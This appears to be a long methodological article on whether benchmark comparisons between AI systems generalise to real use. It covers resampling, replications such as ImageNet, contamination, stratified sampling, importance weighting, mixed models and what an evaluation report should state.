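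Resampling the judges is seldom practical. With three judges there are only ten different resamples, and the interval would depend mostly on which three models the tester chose. Computing the gap between A and B separately for each judge is more informative. If B leads under one of them, the judges disagree, and an interval based on any single judge would not have shown this.

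## Evidence that results on one test set fail to carry over

Resampling the right unit gives a fair standard error for new items from the same source. To check whether results hold for other sources, researchers have run the same systems on several test sets. Scores may fall without changing the order of the systems, the gap between systems may shrink, or the order may reverse. A company choosing between two systems can tolerate lower scores, and a smaller gap matters mainly if the higher-scoring system costs more, but a reversal means the company buys the wrong one.

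### One newspaper as a stand-in for English

For many years, researchers tested programs that analyse English grammar on one section of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection that includes *Wall Street Journal* (WSJ) articles. Søgaard and colleagues, who proposed the stricter threshold of 0.0025, use *WSJ fallacy* to mean the false belief that performance on this section represents performance on other English texts.

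Søgaard and colleagues compared two part-of-speech taggers, LAPOS and Stanford, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Both were trained on the same WSJ articles. The researchers ran them on ten text collections, from 3,000 words of Twitter posts to 162,000 words of transcribed speech, and applied a bootstrap test to each.

The taggers differed significantly on only three collections: the speech, a set of online answers and a set of reviews. LAPOS was better on two of these and Stanford on the other. The taggers did not differ significantly on the newspaper text, so testing on that section alone would not have shown that either tagger was better anywhere. Averaged over the ten collections, the gap was about 0.12 percentage points, and a test that treated each collection as one item gave a p-value of 0.14.

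The three p-values were all 0.002 or lower, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 that limits false positives across ten tests. So the reversal is probably real, although resampling whole conversations or reviews might have given larger p-values.

Limiting sentence length can have a similar effect to changing the source. On emails, LAPOS was significantly better on sentences shorter than 16 words, but not on those shorter than 14 or on those of up to 22 words. By choosing the cut-off, a researcher could have reported a significant difference on eight of the ten collections. Such limits are common in research on translation and parsing, and they narrow the population that the test set can represent.

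### From newspaper text to the Brown corpus

Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how often a system that scores significantly higher than another on one test set also scores higher on other text. They used F1 to compare thousands of pairs of parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

They began with a case where the test set was representative by construction. They treated the Brown corpus, 24,000 sentences from many kinds of publication, as the whole population of English sentences and repeatedly drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. In 942 comparisons the p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06, and in 869 of these (92%) the winner on the test set also won on the full corpus. Theory predicts about 95% if true gaps of every size are equally common in both directions, because a one-sided p-value of 0.05 puts the observed gap 1.64 standard errors above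 zero.

They then ran the test on section 23 of the WSJ text, the standard test section, and checked whether the winners there also won on two other WSJ sections and on the Brown corpus. O'Connor reproduces the results in the lecture slides.

| p-value on section 23 | Same winner on the Brown corpus | Same winner on section 24 | Same winner on section 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.08 | 48% | 74% | 83% |
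| 0.02–0.04 | 51% | 78% | 87% |
| 0.01–0.02 | 54% | 92% | 88% |
| 0.005–0.01 | 56% | 85% | 92% |
| 0.0025–0.005 | 60% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.00125–0.0025 | 73% | 95% | 97% |

Part of the disagreement between newspaper sections is sampling error, because the second section is also a limited sample. If it were as large as section 23 and contained exactly the same kind of text, the score gap on it would have its own standard error of the same size. At a p-value of 0.05, the same parser would then win on both sections in about 88% of cases, which is not far above the 83% for section 22.

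The Brown corpus is much larger, so sampling error cannot explain the results on it. When p-values were near 0.05, the system that won on the newspaper text won on the Brown corpus no more often than expected by chance. Even in the group with the smallest p-values, more than a quarter of the winners lost on the Brown corpus. The bootstrap had worked well when the test sets came from the Brown corpus itself, so the failure did not come from the method. The newspaper text was a biased sample of the wider population, and a p-value does not measure that kind of error.

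Brendan O'Connor's blog post *p-values, CDF’s, NLP etc* welcomes the demonstration but criticises its method. It recommends plotting each system's Brown corpus score against its WSJ score, with standard errors, because significance tests don't show the sizes of the gaps. The criticism is fair, because the table counts a parser that falls behind by a hundredth of a point the same as one that falls behind by two points, so it can't show whether the gaps mostly shrank towards zero or turned into real losses.

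O'Connor had also argued that the paper's curves of p-values against score gains merely traced the null distribution of each data set. Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick replied to this argument in a comment on the post, saying that every pair of systems has its own null distribution because the variance of the difference varies between pairs. Berg-Kirkpatrick praised the post's "good points" in general terms but did not discuss comparing effect sizes.

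### Rebuilding ImageNet

The best-known direct comparison comes from image recognition. ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning their models to the two test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same labelling task. They then tested dozens of existing models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

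Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Given this slope, a 5-point gap between two models on the original ImageNet test set becomes about 5.6 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, where the slope is 1.69, the same gap becomes about 8.5 points.

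The order was less stable among models with nearly equal scores. The model that ranked first on the original ImageNet set, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, rounded to one decimal place. Losing a 0.4-point lead is unsurprising when each new score has a margin of error of about 1 point.

Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts. The first is sampling error, which could account for at most 1 or 2 percentage points with 10,000 images. A second possible cause is tuning, since researchers had chosen models partly for their scores on the original images. A third is a difference between the two populations of images, which corresponds to selection bias in the earlier decomposition.

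To investigate the third cause, they varied how they chose images from their candidate pool. Each image had a *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object.

| Images chosen for the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| With a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
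| With the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest modern models in the study. An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how strictly the images were screened.

Even the matched set was badly matched. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to noise in the selection frequencies, each of which came from only about ten workers. They illustrate it with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. To find fair coins that match the trick ones, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps those that land heads each time. A few fair coins will pass, but further flips would show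 that they are still fair.

In the same way, many Flickr photographs passed because their ten workers happened to be generous. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original set and 73% for the new one. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and found 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were harder. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

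The same problem arises when someone builds a replacement for an old benchmark and matches its difficulty using a few noisy ratings. New ratings of the chosen items, not used to select them, would reveal the mismatch. In the ImageNet case, the mismatch mainly affected the scores, because all the models were tested on the same harder images.

### Why the order can hold when scores fall

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Every image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Every system has a single skill level, *s*. The probability that the system is right rises smoothly as its skill exceeds the image's difficulty, and its accuracy on the test set works out as

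accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. Applied to systems A and B, with μ = 0 and σ = 1 on the original test set, the formula gives these results.

| Test set | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 65.0% | 5.0 points |
| Harder questions, same spread of difficulty | 50.0% | 44.5% | 5.5 points |
| Same average difficulty, twice the spread | 63.0% | 59.6% | 3.4 points |

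In the model, the system with more skill has the higher accuracy on every test set, so scores can fall and gaps can shrink, but the ranking never reverses. A reversal requires systems that are good at different things, as when A was better at arithmetic and B at contracts. The ImageNet models were probably more alike than A and B. Recht and colleagues note that models based on the same kind of neural network shared many errors on CIFAR-10.

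*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data for several image tasks, including satellite and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for the Camelyon17 images of human tissue and for some artificially distorted photographs. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can become negative when the data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. In that case, models that score higher on familiar data tend to score lower on shifted data.

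*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about error rates, because models that do well on it also tend to do well on other image benchmarks. This is a reasonable argument for using ImageNet to track progress over a decade, but a weaker one for using it to choose between two close competitors. The accuracies of the tested models ranged from 21% to 83%, and a few changes in rank between models with similar accuracy barely affect a correlation over such a wide range.

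### Language models and agents

Studies of language models have found a similar mix of stable rankings and local reversals. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on four common-sense benchmarks and on a revised version of each. The revisions removed flawed questions or reworded them. The models' ranking stayed largely the same on three of the revisions but not on WinoWhat, which rewords the questions of WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

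The agreement is less impressive for revisions that only removed questions. GoldenSwag keeps about 1,500 of the 10,000 questions in HellaSwag, so a model's results on the smaller set are part of its results on the larger one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) avoids this overlap when it checks its ranking of models against outside benchmarks. Before comparing the ranking with the full version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it drops a small version of that benchmark from the ranking.

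Gevers and Daelemans also asked whether the benchmarks predict performance on eight other tasks that need common sense. They controlled for model size and general ability and tested the predictions on held-out model families. The benchmarks improved predictions most on two tasks, one about characters who hold false beliefs and one about whether stories are physically possible. They barely improved predictions on sarcasm or on CEI, a task on social and emotional reasoning. Revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. Small test sets may explain some of the failures. CEI has only 31 questions, so a model that scores 50% on it has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

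A rank correlation between two test sets can overstate how often they agree on which of two systems is better. If scores are roughly normally distributed, about 9% of pairs of systems change order when the correlation is 0.96, about 15% when it is 0.88, and about 21% when it is 0.78.

*SHELF* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, on one synthetic collection and two natural ones. The models' rankings on the two natural collections had a correlation of 0.958. In an earlier comparison with fewer models, the ranking on the synthetic collection had correlations of 0.877 and 0.777 with the rankings on the natural ones. The synthetic data were therefore good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but would have reversed the order of perhaps one pair of models in five or six.

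The order of two models on a benchmark is easier to predict from other benchmarks when their scores are further apart. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. On the median benchmark, it correctly ordered 88% of model pairs whose true scores differed by at least two points. This was easier than predicting both scores, because in some pairs one score was already known. Accuracy was lower when nearly tied models were included.

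### Benchmark results and results in use

All of these studies compare one test set with another. A company would rather know whether the system that scores higher on a benchmark also works better for its own customers, and finding that out requires records of both systems' results in use.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers to a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark and deployment results for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The researchers' own evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They repeated each task five times and varied the wording of instructions, the data formats and the technical conditions.

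Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped with serious faults, such as a service that stopped responding, yet failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. This matters for population claims because a benchmark usually gives each task in one carefully edited form, whereas users phrase it in many ways. If A is more sensitive to wording than B, A's lead on the benchmark could disappear in actual use, even if the benchmark covers the right topics.

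Whether a score is good enough also depends on how the system is used. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person who checks its work, but not for working alone. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably. The researchers' results show that reliability and accuracy are different properties, but don't measure how often the agent that scores best on a benchmark does worse than another in deployment.

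### How a fair test set goes stale

A test set that was representative when published may not remain so. One cause is *contamination*, which occurs when test questions and their answers enter a model's training data. Most benchmarks are public, and language models learn from huge collections of web text, so a developer can contaminate a model without intending to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which models reached unrealistic scores by memorising such data, and others in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically.

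A small amount of contamination can produce a lead like A's. Suppose that A would answer 65% of new questions correctly, the same as B. If A had memorised 29 of the 200 test questions, it would get those 29 right and, on average, 65% of the other 171, for a total of about 140, which matches its observed score of 70%. The memorised questions look like any others in the results, so neither the bootstrap nor the randomisation test can detect them. Pairing doesn't help either, unless B has memorised the same questions. The fixed-benchmark claim would still be true, since A did score higher on these 200 questions, but the score would no longer measure the same ability in both systems.

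Benchmark developers can test whether results carry over by keeping some tasks private. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which ranks 25 agents, reports that scores on private and public tasks differed by 2.7 points on average. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.87, so about 20 of the 300 pairs of agents were in a different order. Those changes may reflect contamination, sampling error or a difference in the tasks. Separately, the study compared each pair only on tasks that both agents could solve alone, and the order of 6 of the 300 pairs reversed.

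A gap between public and private scores is ambiguous in the same way as the drop on the new ImageNet images. If every model loses about the same amount, the private tasks may be harder. Contamination is a more likely explanation if the loss is concentrated in models trained after the benchmark appeared.

Test sets also become less reliable with long reuse, even if no model trains on them. Researchers keep the changes that raise the test score, and some of those changes help only on the particular items in the test set. O'Connor's post describes the WSJ text as presumably over-optimised after 15 years of such work. This could help explain why wins on one newspaper section carried over to other newspaper sections much better than to the Brown corpus, although a difference in the kind of text would have the same effect.

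The ImageNet study partly tested whether tuning to the old images had produced much of the progress. If it had, later models should have lost more accuracy on the new images than earlier ones, but they lost less. CIFAR-10 takes little compute to use and had probably undergone more tuning than ImageNet, but it showed no sign of the problem either. Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Researchers may have made limited use of test scores, mostly adopting a model only when it clearly beat the previous best. Or the usual training methods may produce models so similar that choosing among them left little room to overfit.

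Their result does not rule out overfitting that inflated all the models' scores by the same amount, because the order and the slope would look the same. The models also had not trained on the test images, so the result does not apply to a language model that has seen the test questions and answers.

### Keeping the test data secret

One response to both problems is *sequestered* test data, which developers never see. On 27 July 2026, NIST announced the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). This voluntary programme runs submitted models on hidden data (NIST, 2026). Organisations can submit a data set from their own field, with a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit models and compare them with others on the same data.

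The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. It launched with results from only one model, so it could not yet compare systems. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tests, and the public results will include measures of uncertainty.

Keeping the test items secret prevents developers from training on them and makes it harder to tune a system to them. Developers can still do some tuning if they can submit many versions and keep the one with the best score. The arrangement for data providers also deals with part of the selection problem, since a hospital that submits its own records gets results on the kind of data it has. For anyone else, hidden data can be as unrepresentative as public data. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on the programme's tasks "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks, but suggest that some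 generalisation may become possible in some circumstances once there are many data sets.

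## Sampling, reweighting and modelling for the inputs that matter

Most testers start from a benchmark that someone else wrote, but they can still make the comparison better reflect actual use. They can draw a new test set from usage records, reweight their existing results, or fit a statistical model to those results. They can also work out how much the inputs in use would have to differ from the benchmark's to reverse the result.

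### Sampling from usage records

To sample, the tester first defines the target population, such as all the questions that a company's customers asked in October. The tester then draws questions at random from the log, runs A and B on each one, grades the answers and applies either test as usual. Because the draw is random, the p-value and the interval apply to the whole log.

In the earlier example, 40% of the customers' questions were of type 1, where A leads by 10 points, and 60% were of type 2, where B leads by 10. If the systems disagree as often within each type as they did on the test set, the lead on 200 randomly drawn questions has a standard error of about 2.9 points. B's true lead is only 2 points, so detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,200 questions.

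*Stratified sampling* removes part of the error. The tester sorts the log into types, called *strata*, draws a fixed number of questions from each, and combines the results:

lead = sum over types of *W* × (lead on that type)

variance of the lead = sum over types of *W*² × *V* / *n*

Here *W* is the type's share of use, *V* is the variance of the score difference on one question of that type, and *n* is the number of questions drawn. With 80 questions of type 1 and 120 of type 2, the standard error falls only from 2.9 to 2.8 points, because the difference between the types accounts for 6% of the variation between individual questions.

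The saving was much larger at Pinterest, an image-sharing service. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests changes to its search engine on live traffic. Pinterest samples queries that users made under both the old and the new version, which makes the comparison paired, and rates the top 25 results for each. The strata combine a query's subject, such as beauty or art, with its popularity. Pinterest uses *optimal allocation*, which draws from each stratum in proportion to *W* × √*V*, so common and variable strata get more queries.

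With 2,000 queries, stratification cut the standard deviation of the relevance score from 0.184 to 0.096. With 5,000 queries it was 0.061, perhaps because a larger sample allows finer strata. The smallest change the company could reliably detect fell from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less. Cutting the standard deviation to a third and using 2.5 times as many queries together reduce the smallest detectable change by a factor of about 4.8, which is most of that improvement.

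Even this design narrows the population, because it leaves out queries that occurred under only one of the two versions. Wang and colleagues call the restriction deliberate and deny that it favours common queries. But a query typed only once cannot occur under both versions, and one typed by two users will do so at most half the time, so the results apply less well to the rarest searches.

A test set drawn from usage records may not represent usage. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a game, sampled 200 sessions from about four weeks of logs: 80 with short factual questions, 60 with a continuing coaching goal and 60 that depended on earlier turns. These quotas were set to give each metric enough cases, not to match each type's share of use, so an unweighted average over the 200 sessions does not estimate performance for the game's players.

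Before releasing a model, OpenAI researchers replay past conversations with it to see how it would respond. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the resulting forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. For categories whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. A set of hand-picked, challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This is strong evidence for sampling from use, though it covers one release and only the larger changes.

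The researchers argue that with a representative sample of conversations, coverage becomes largely a matter of sample size. That holds for the population in the logs, which is narrower than everyone who will use the model. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. The logs also contain conversations with older models, and people may ask a better model for different things.

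Outside testers seldom have such logs. OpenAI has also studied whether a representative sample of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, can stand in for its own recent traffic. A company that used WildChat to choose between A and B would have to check whether those conversations resemble the ones its own customers have.

### Grading a sample that has no answer key

Logged questions don't come with correct answers, so a person or a model has to grade both systems' replies. Pinterest trained a model on about 800,000 human ratings to do this, which cut the cost per rating by more than 99%. The model's scores were too high by about 0.02 per query on average, but the error disappeared when Wang and colleagues subtracted one version's score from the other's.

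The error does not cancel if the judge favours one system. Arawjo simulates a tester who compares two versions of a writing assistant on 60 items with an AI judge that rewards length. The plainer version is truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but it writes shorter text, so the judge scores it 0.08 points lower.

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects for this with a small number of human grades.

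1. The AI judge grades both systems on all *N* sampled items.
2. People grade both systems on *n* of those items, drawn at random.
3. The corrected lead is the human lead on the *n* items, plus *b* × (the judge's lead on all *N* items − the judge's lead on the *n* items).

Suppose the judge scores A 8 points ahead on 1,000 questions and 9 points ahead on the 100 that people also graded, while the people score A 3 points ahead on those 100. The corrected lead is 3 + *b*(8 − 9), which is 2 points when *b* = 1. The factor *b* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for a judge that agrees poorly with people. In Arawjo's simulation, 15 human grades per version moved the estimate from −0.08 to +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Across 60 random draws from the same simulation, the plainer version led by an average of 0.24 points with the judge alone and 1.46 points with the correction. The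 correction changed the verdict in about 63% of the draws.

The human grades are worth as much as

*n* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

grades without a judge, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge and the people. With 100 human grades, 1,000 items and *ρ*² = 0.4, that is 156 grades. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile from about that level of agreement and useless below 0.2. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive the same formula for estimating accuracy separately on each type of item, which is what a tester needs before combining types.

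The correction also relies on a representative sample, but here the tester can ensure one by choosing the items for human grading at random rather than picking those that look interesting.

### Reweighting an existing test set

A tester who already has benchmark results may not need new questions. If the benchmark contains the right types in the wrong proportions, each type can get a weight:

weight = (type's share of use) / (type's share of the test set)

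| | Share of test set | Share of use | Weight | A's lead | Contribution to the lead in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 75% | 40% | 0.53 | +10 points | +4 points |
| Type 2 | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | −10 points | −6 points |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | | | **−2 points** |

Each type 1 question now counts about half as much as before, and each type 2 question 2.4 times as much. The weighted average is B's lead in actual use, 2 points.

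This is a case of *importance weighting*. If an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in the test set and *q*(*x*) in use, its weight is *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Averaging the weighted differences over the test set multiplies each difference by *p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which is *q*(*x*), so the result is the average difference in use.

Estimating the share of each question type in use takes little work, since the tester only has to sort logged questions by type, without grading any answers. With 100 logged questions, the estimated share of type 2 would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which adds only about 1 point of uncertainty to the lead.

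The paired bootstrap needs one change, which is to resample within types.

1. Draw 150 questions with replacement from type 1 and 50 from type 2, keeping both systems' results together.
2. Compute A's lead on each type.
3. Multiply the two leads by 0.40 and 0.60, add them, and store the sum.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the stored values.

The standard error is 3.7 points and the interval runs from about −9 to +5. For the randomisation test, the tester swaps results within questions as usual but recomputes the weighted lead each time, which gives p = 0.64. Neither system is clearly better for these users. The original analysis gave A a 5-point lead, but its typical error was 7.5 points, compared with 3.7 here.

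Unequal weights also waste information. If score differences are equally variable in every type, a weighted test set is as precise as a random sample of

*n*_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

questions. For the example this is 200² / (150 × 0.53² + 50 × 2.4²), or about 121. If only 10 of the 200 questions had been of type 2, each would have had a weight of 12 and the whole set would have been worth only 27 questions.

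Losing some precision in the overall average is sometimes worth it to measure rare items better. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), 950 of every 1,000 items in use are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defects that a grader should catch. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 items of each kind, one miss changes it by only 2.5 points. However, those 120 items must be weighted to estimate the overall average, and they then give about the same precision as 44 random ones.

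Reweighting fails when the test set lacks a type that occurs in use, because the weight would then require dividing by zero. Suppose 10% of customers ask about photographs, which the benchmark doesn't cover, and the rest split 40 to 60 as before. A's lead in use is then

−1.8 + 0.10 × (A's lead on photographs)

which could be anywhere from −11.8 to +8.2 points. A would be the better system overall if it led by more than 18 points on photographs. A tester who simply drops the missing type and rescales the other weights is assuming, without evidence, that B leads by 2 points there as well.

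The other condition is that the lead within each type is the same in use as in the test set. It fails if, for example, customers' contracts are longer than the benchmark's and B's lead grows or disappears with length. Zhang and colleagues' method for usage-weighted scores assumes both conditions, but their experiments cover only the scores for separate types, so they don't show how well the conditions hold in practice. Finer types make the second condition more plausible, but they leave fewer test questions of each type and make it more likely that some type has none.

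Neural networks can estimate the weights, so nobody has to sort inputs into types by hand. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on an old one. It trains a separate network on each benchmark's prompts to estimate how probable a prompt is there, and uses the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight. Any error in these estimates distorts the weights, and the user can't easily inspect the weights.

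*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark authors publish usage-weighted scores for a few standard settings. BIG-bench's average, for example, doesn't describe typical use, because many of its 204 tasks are unusual by design.

### Modelling questions as random draws

A *mixed model* describes every answer with one formula and treats some of its terms as random draws from a wider population. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, uses a common form. Applied to systems that answer questions, it is

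logit(probability that system *k* is right on question *i*) = *β*₀ + *β*ₖ + *u*ᵢ

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, *β*ₖ is the system's skill, and *u*ᵢ is how easy the question is. The model assumes that the *u*ᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and it estimates its width from the data.

You can fit the model to A and B by hand. On any question, easy or hard, the probability that only A is right divided by the probability that only B is right equals *e* to the power of A's advantage in skill. The observed ratio is 20/10, so the advantage is ln 2 = 0.69, and A's odds of being right on a given question are twice B's. The standard error is √(1/20 + 1/10) = 0.39, which gives p = 0.07. The ordinary paired test gives the same p-value, and the model adds nothing to a comparison of two systems with one answer each per question.

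Modelling question difficulty helps more when there are many systems or repeated answers, because all of them contribute to estimating it for each question. Keller and colleagues fitted such a model to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. Its intervals for accuracy on new questions were narrower even than those from averaging over repeated answers, and the estimated scores hardly changed.

The model's difficulty estimates are also useful for choosing strata. According to NIST, chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were harder for the LLMs than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the LLMs. Subject would therefore be a better basis for reweighting GPQA-Diamond than those labels.

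The narrower intervals depend on the model being right. NIST notes that testers can check some of the assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, but can't tell from the results whether the benchmark's questions are a random draw from the population of interest. In the running example, the formula above makes A's odds twice B's on every question, including the contract questions on which B is better. The tester can add a term that lets the advantage differ by type, which makes A's odds six times B's on type 1 and about 0.3 times B's on type 2. The tester still needs the 40% and 60% shares to turn those figures into a lead on the customers' questions.

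*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares methods for predicting the time until an event. Its statistical model has a random term for each data set and lets a method's advantage depend on features of the data set, such as its size and the share of cases in which the event had not yet happened. Such a model can show which method suits which kind of data if it includes the features that matter.

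Leaving out such terms can make a result look too certain. In the study of AI reviewers, the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046 in a paired analysis by paper and below 0.001 in the mixed model. The study attributes the lower p-value to the mixed model's greater power. But the mixed model's formula gives each paper one term that all reviewers share, so a reviewer who does unusually well on a few papers counts as having many independent successes. This is the same mistake as treating questions about one document as unrelated, and it probably explains part of the drop in the p-value.

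Repeated runs need the same care. The documentation of tidyverse, a family of packages for the statistics language R, recommends mixed models for them because ignoring the repetition would leave the analysis with too little power. For a claim about a population, ignoring it usually causes the opposite problem, because counting five answers to one question as five questions makes the interval too narrow.

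### How different the mix must be to reverse the result

Often nobody knows the mix in use. The tester can then compute the lead for every plausible mix and see where it changes sign.

| Type 2's share of use | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 points | +4.2 to +15.8 |
| 25% (the test set) | +5 points | −0.2 to +10.2 |
| 50% | 0 points | −6.4 to +6.4 |
| 60% | −2 points | −9.2 to +5.2 |
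| 75% | −5 points | −13.7 to +3.7 |
| 100% | −10 points | −21.4 to +1.4 |

A's estimated lead over B is 10 − 20 × (type 2's share), so B leads when type 2 makes up more than half of use. A company sure that most of its customers ask about contracts can tell which system has the higher estimated score without knowing the exact percentage.

A's lead is statistically significant only if type 2 makes up less than about 24% of use, and B's lead is not significant for any mix, even one that is all type 2. The intervals are wide because there are only 50 questions of type 2. If type 2 makes up 60% of use, these questions account for 90% of the variance of the weighted lead. Adding 100 more of them would cut the standard error from 3.7 to 2.3 points, while adding 100 questions of type 1 would cut it only to 3.6.

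For a feature that nobody recorded, the selection bias is also the error in the feature's share multiplied by its effect on A's lead. To cancel a 5-point lead, a feature that is 25 percentage points more common in the test set than in use would have to change A's lead by 20 points. A feature that is only 10 percentage points more common would have to change it by 50. The tester can judge whether any plausible feature, such as question length or language, has an effect that large.

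### What a report of a comparison should state

A reader needs six facts to judge a claim that one system is better than another. The table gives these facts for the weighted comparison of A and B, and shows which ones software can work out from a table of scores.

| Fact | In the running example | Can software work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All questions that customers asked in October | No |
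| How the tester chose the items | A published benchmark, reweighted to 40% type 1 and 60% type 2 | No |
| Resampled unit | Single questions, drawn within type | Only if the table marks clusters and types |
| Interval | −9.2 to +5.2 points for A's lead | Yes |
| Test | Two-sided randomisation test on the weighted lead, p = 0.64 | Yes |
| Number of comparisons | One | Only for systems in the table |

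Many papers report none of this. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Software can raise that share. The library Chandrahas describes produces a single line with the score difference, the interval, the test and its p-value, and the number of items, and it can optionally resample clusters and correct for multiple comparisons.

The correction matters for rankings. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine LLMs on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. Only average scores were public, so the analysis could not be paired. A paired analysis would probably have distinguished more of the models, and publishing item-by-item results would let readers run one.

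Several tools now choose the statistical test automatically. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes one that chooses based on the type of score, the number of items and whether the scores look normally distributed. Mitra motivates the tool by the need to test on samples that reflect real queries, but its selection rules don't depend on where the items came from. A tester could therefore get a tiny p-value from 100,000 unrepresentative questions. Arawjo's tool also leaves the creation of the test set out of scope, and Arawjo writes that it "does not care about data provenance".

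Automatic test selection can also change the hypothesis without the user noticing. When graded scores aren't normally distributed, Mitra's rules recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the item differences by size and compares the total ranks in favour of each system. In the earlier example of two essay writers with equal averages, A scores 1 mark more on 90% of topics and 9 marks less on the rest. On 1,000 topics, A would get about 81% of the rank total, and the test would strongly favour A. Arawjo's tool uses the same test to compare two systems on graded scores, but its interval is for the average difference, so the interval and the p-value can support different conclusions.

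The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guidelines recommend that they state what they want to measure and why before testing, match the conditions of use as far as practical, and consider whether the benchmark has enough items. They do not cover interpreting results or building new evaluations, so they give little help with generalising from a benchmark result to a population. The draft they build on, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, does include a section on analysing and reporting results.

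When people grade a subset of the items to correct an AI judge, Arawjo's tool compares that subset with the full set and warns if it doesn't look like a random sample. If a tester has usage logs, software could compare the benchmark with them in the same way, starting with the share of each type of question.
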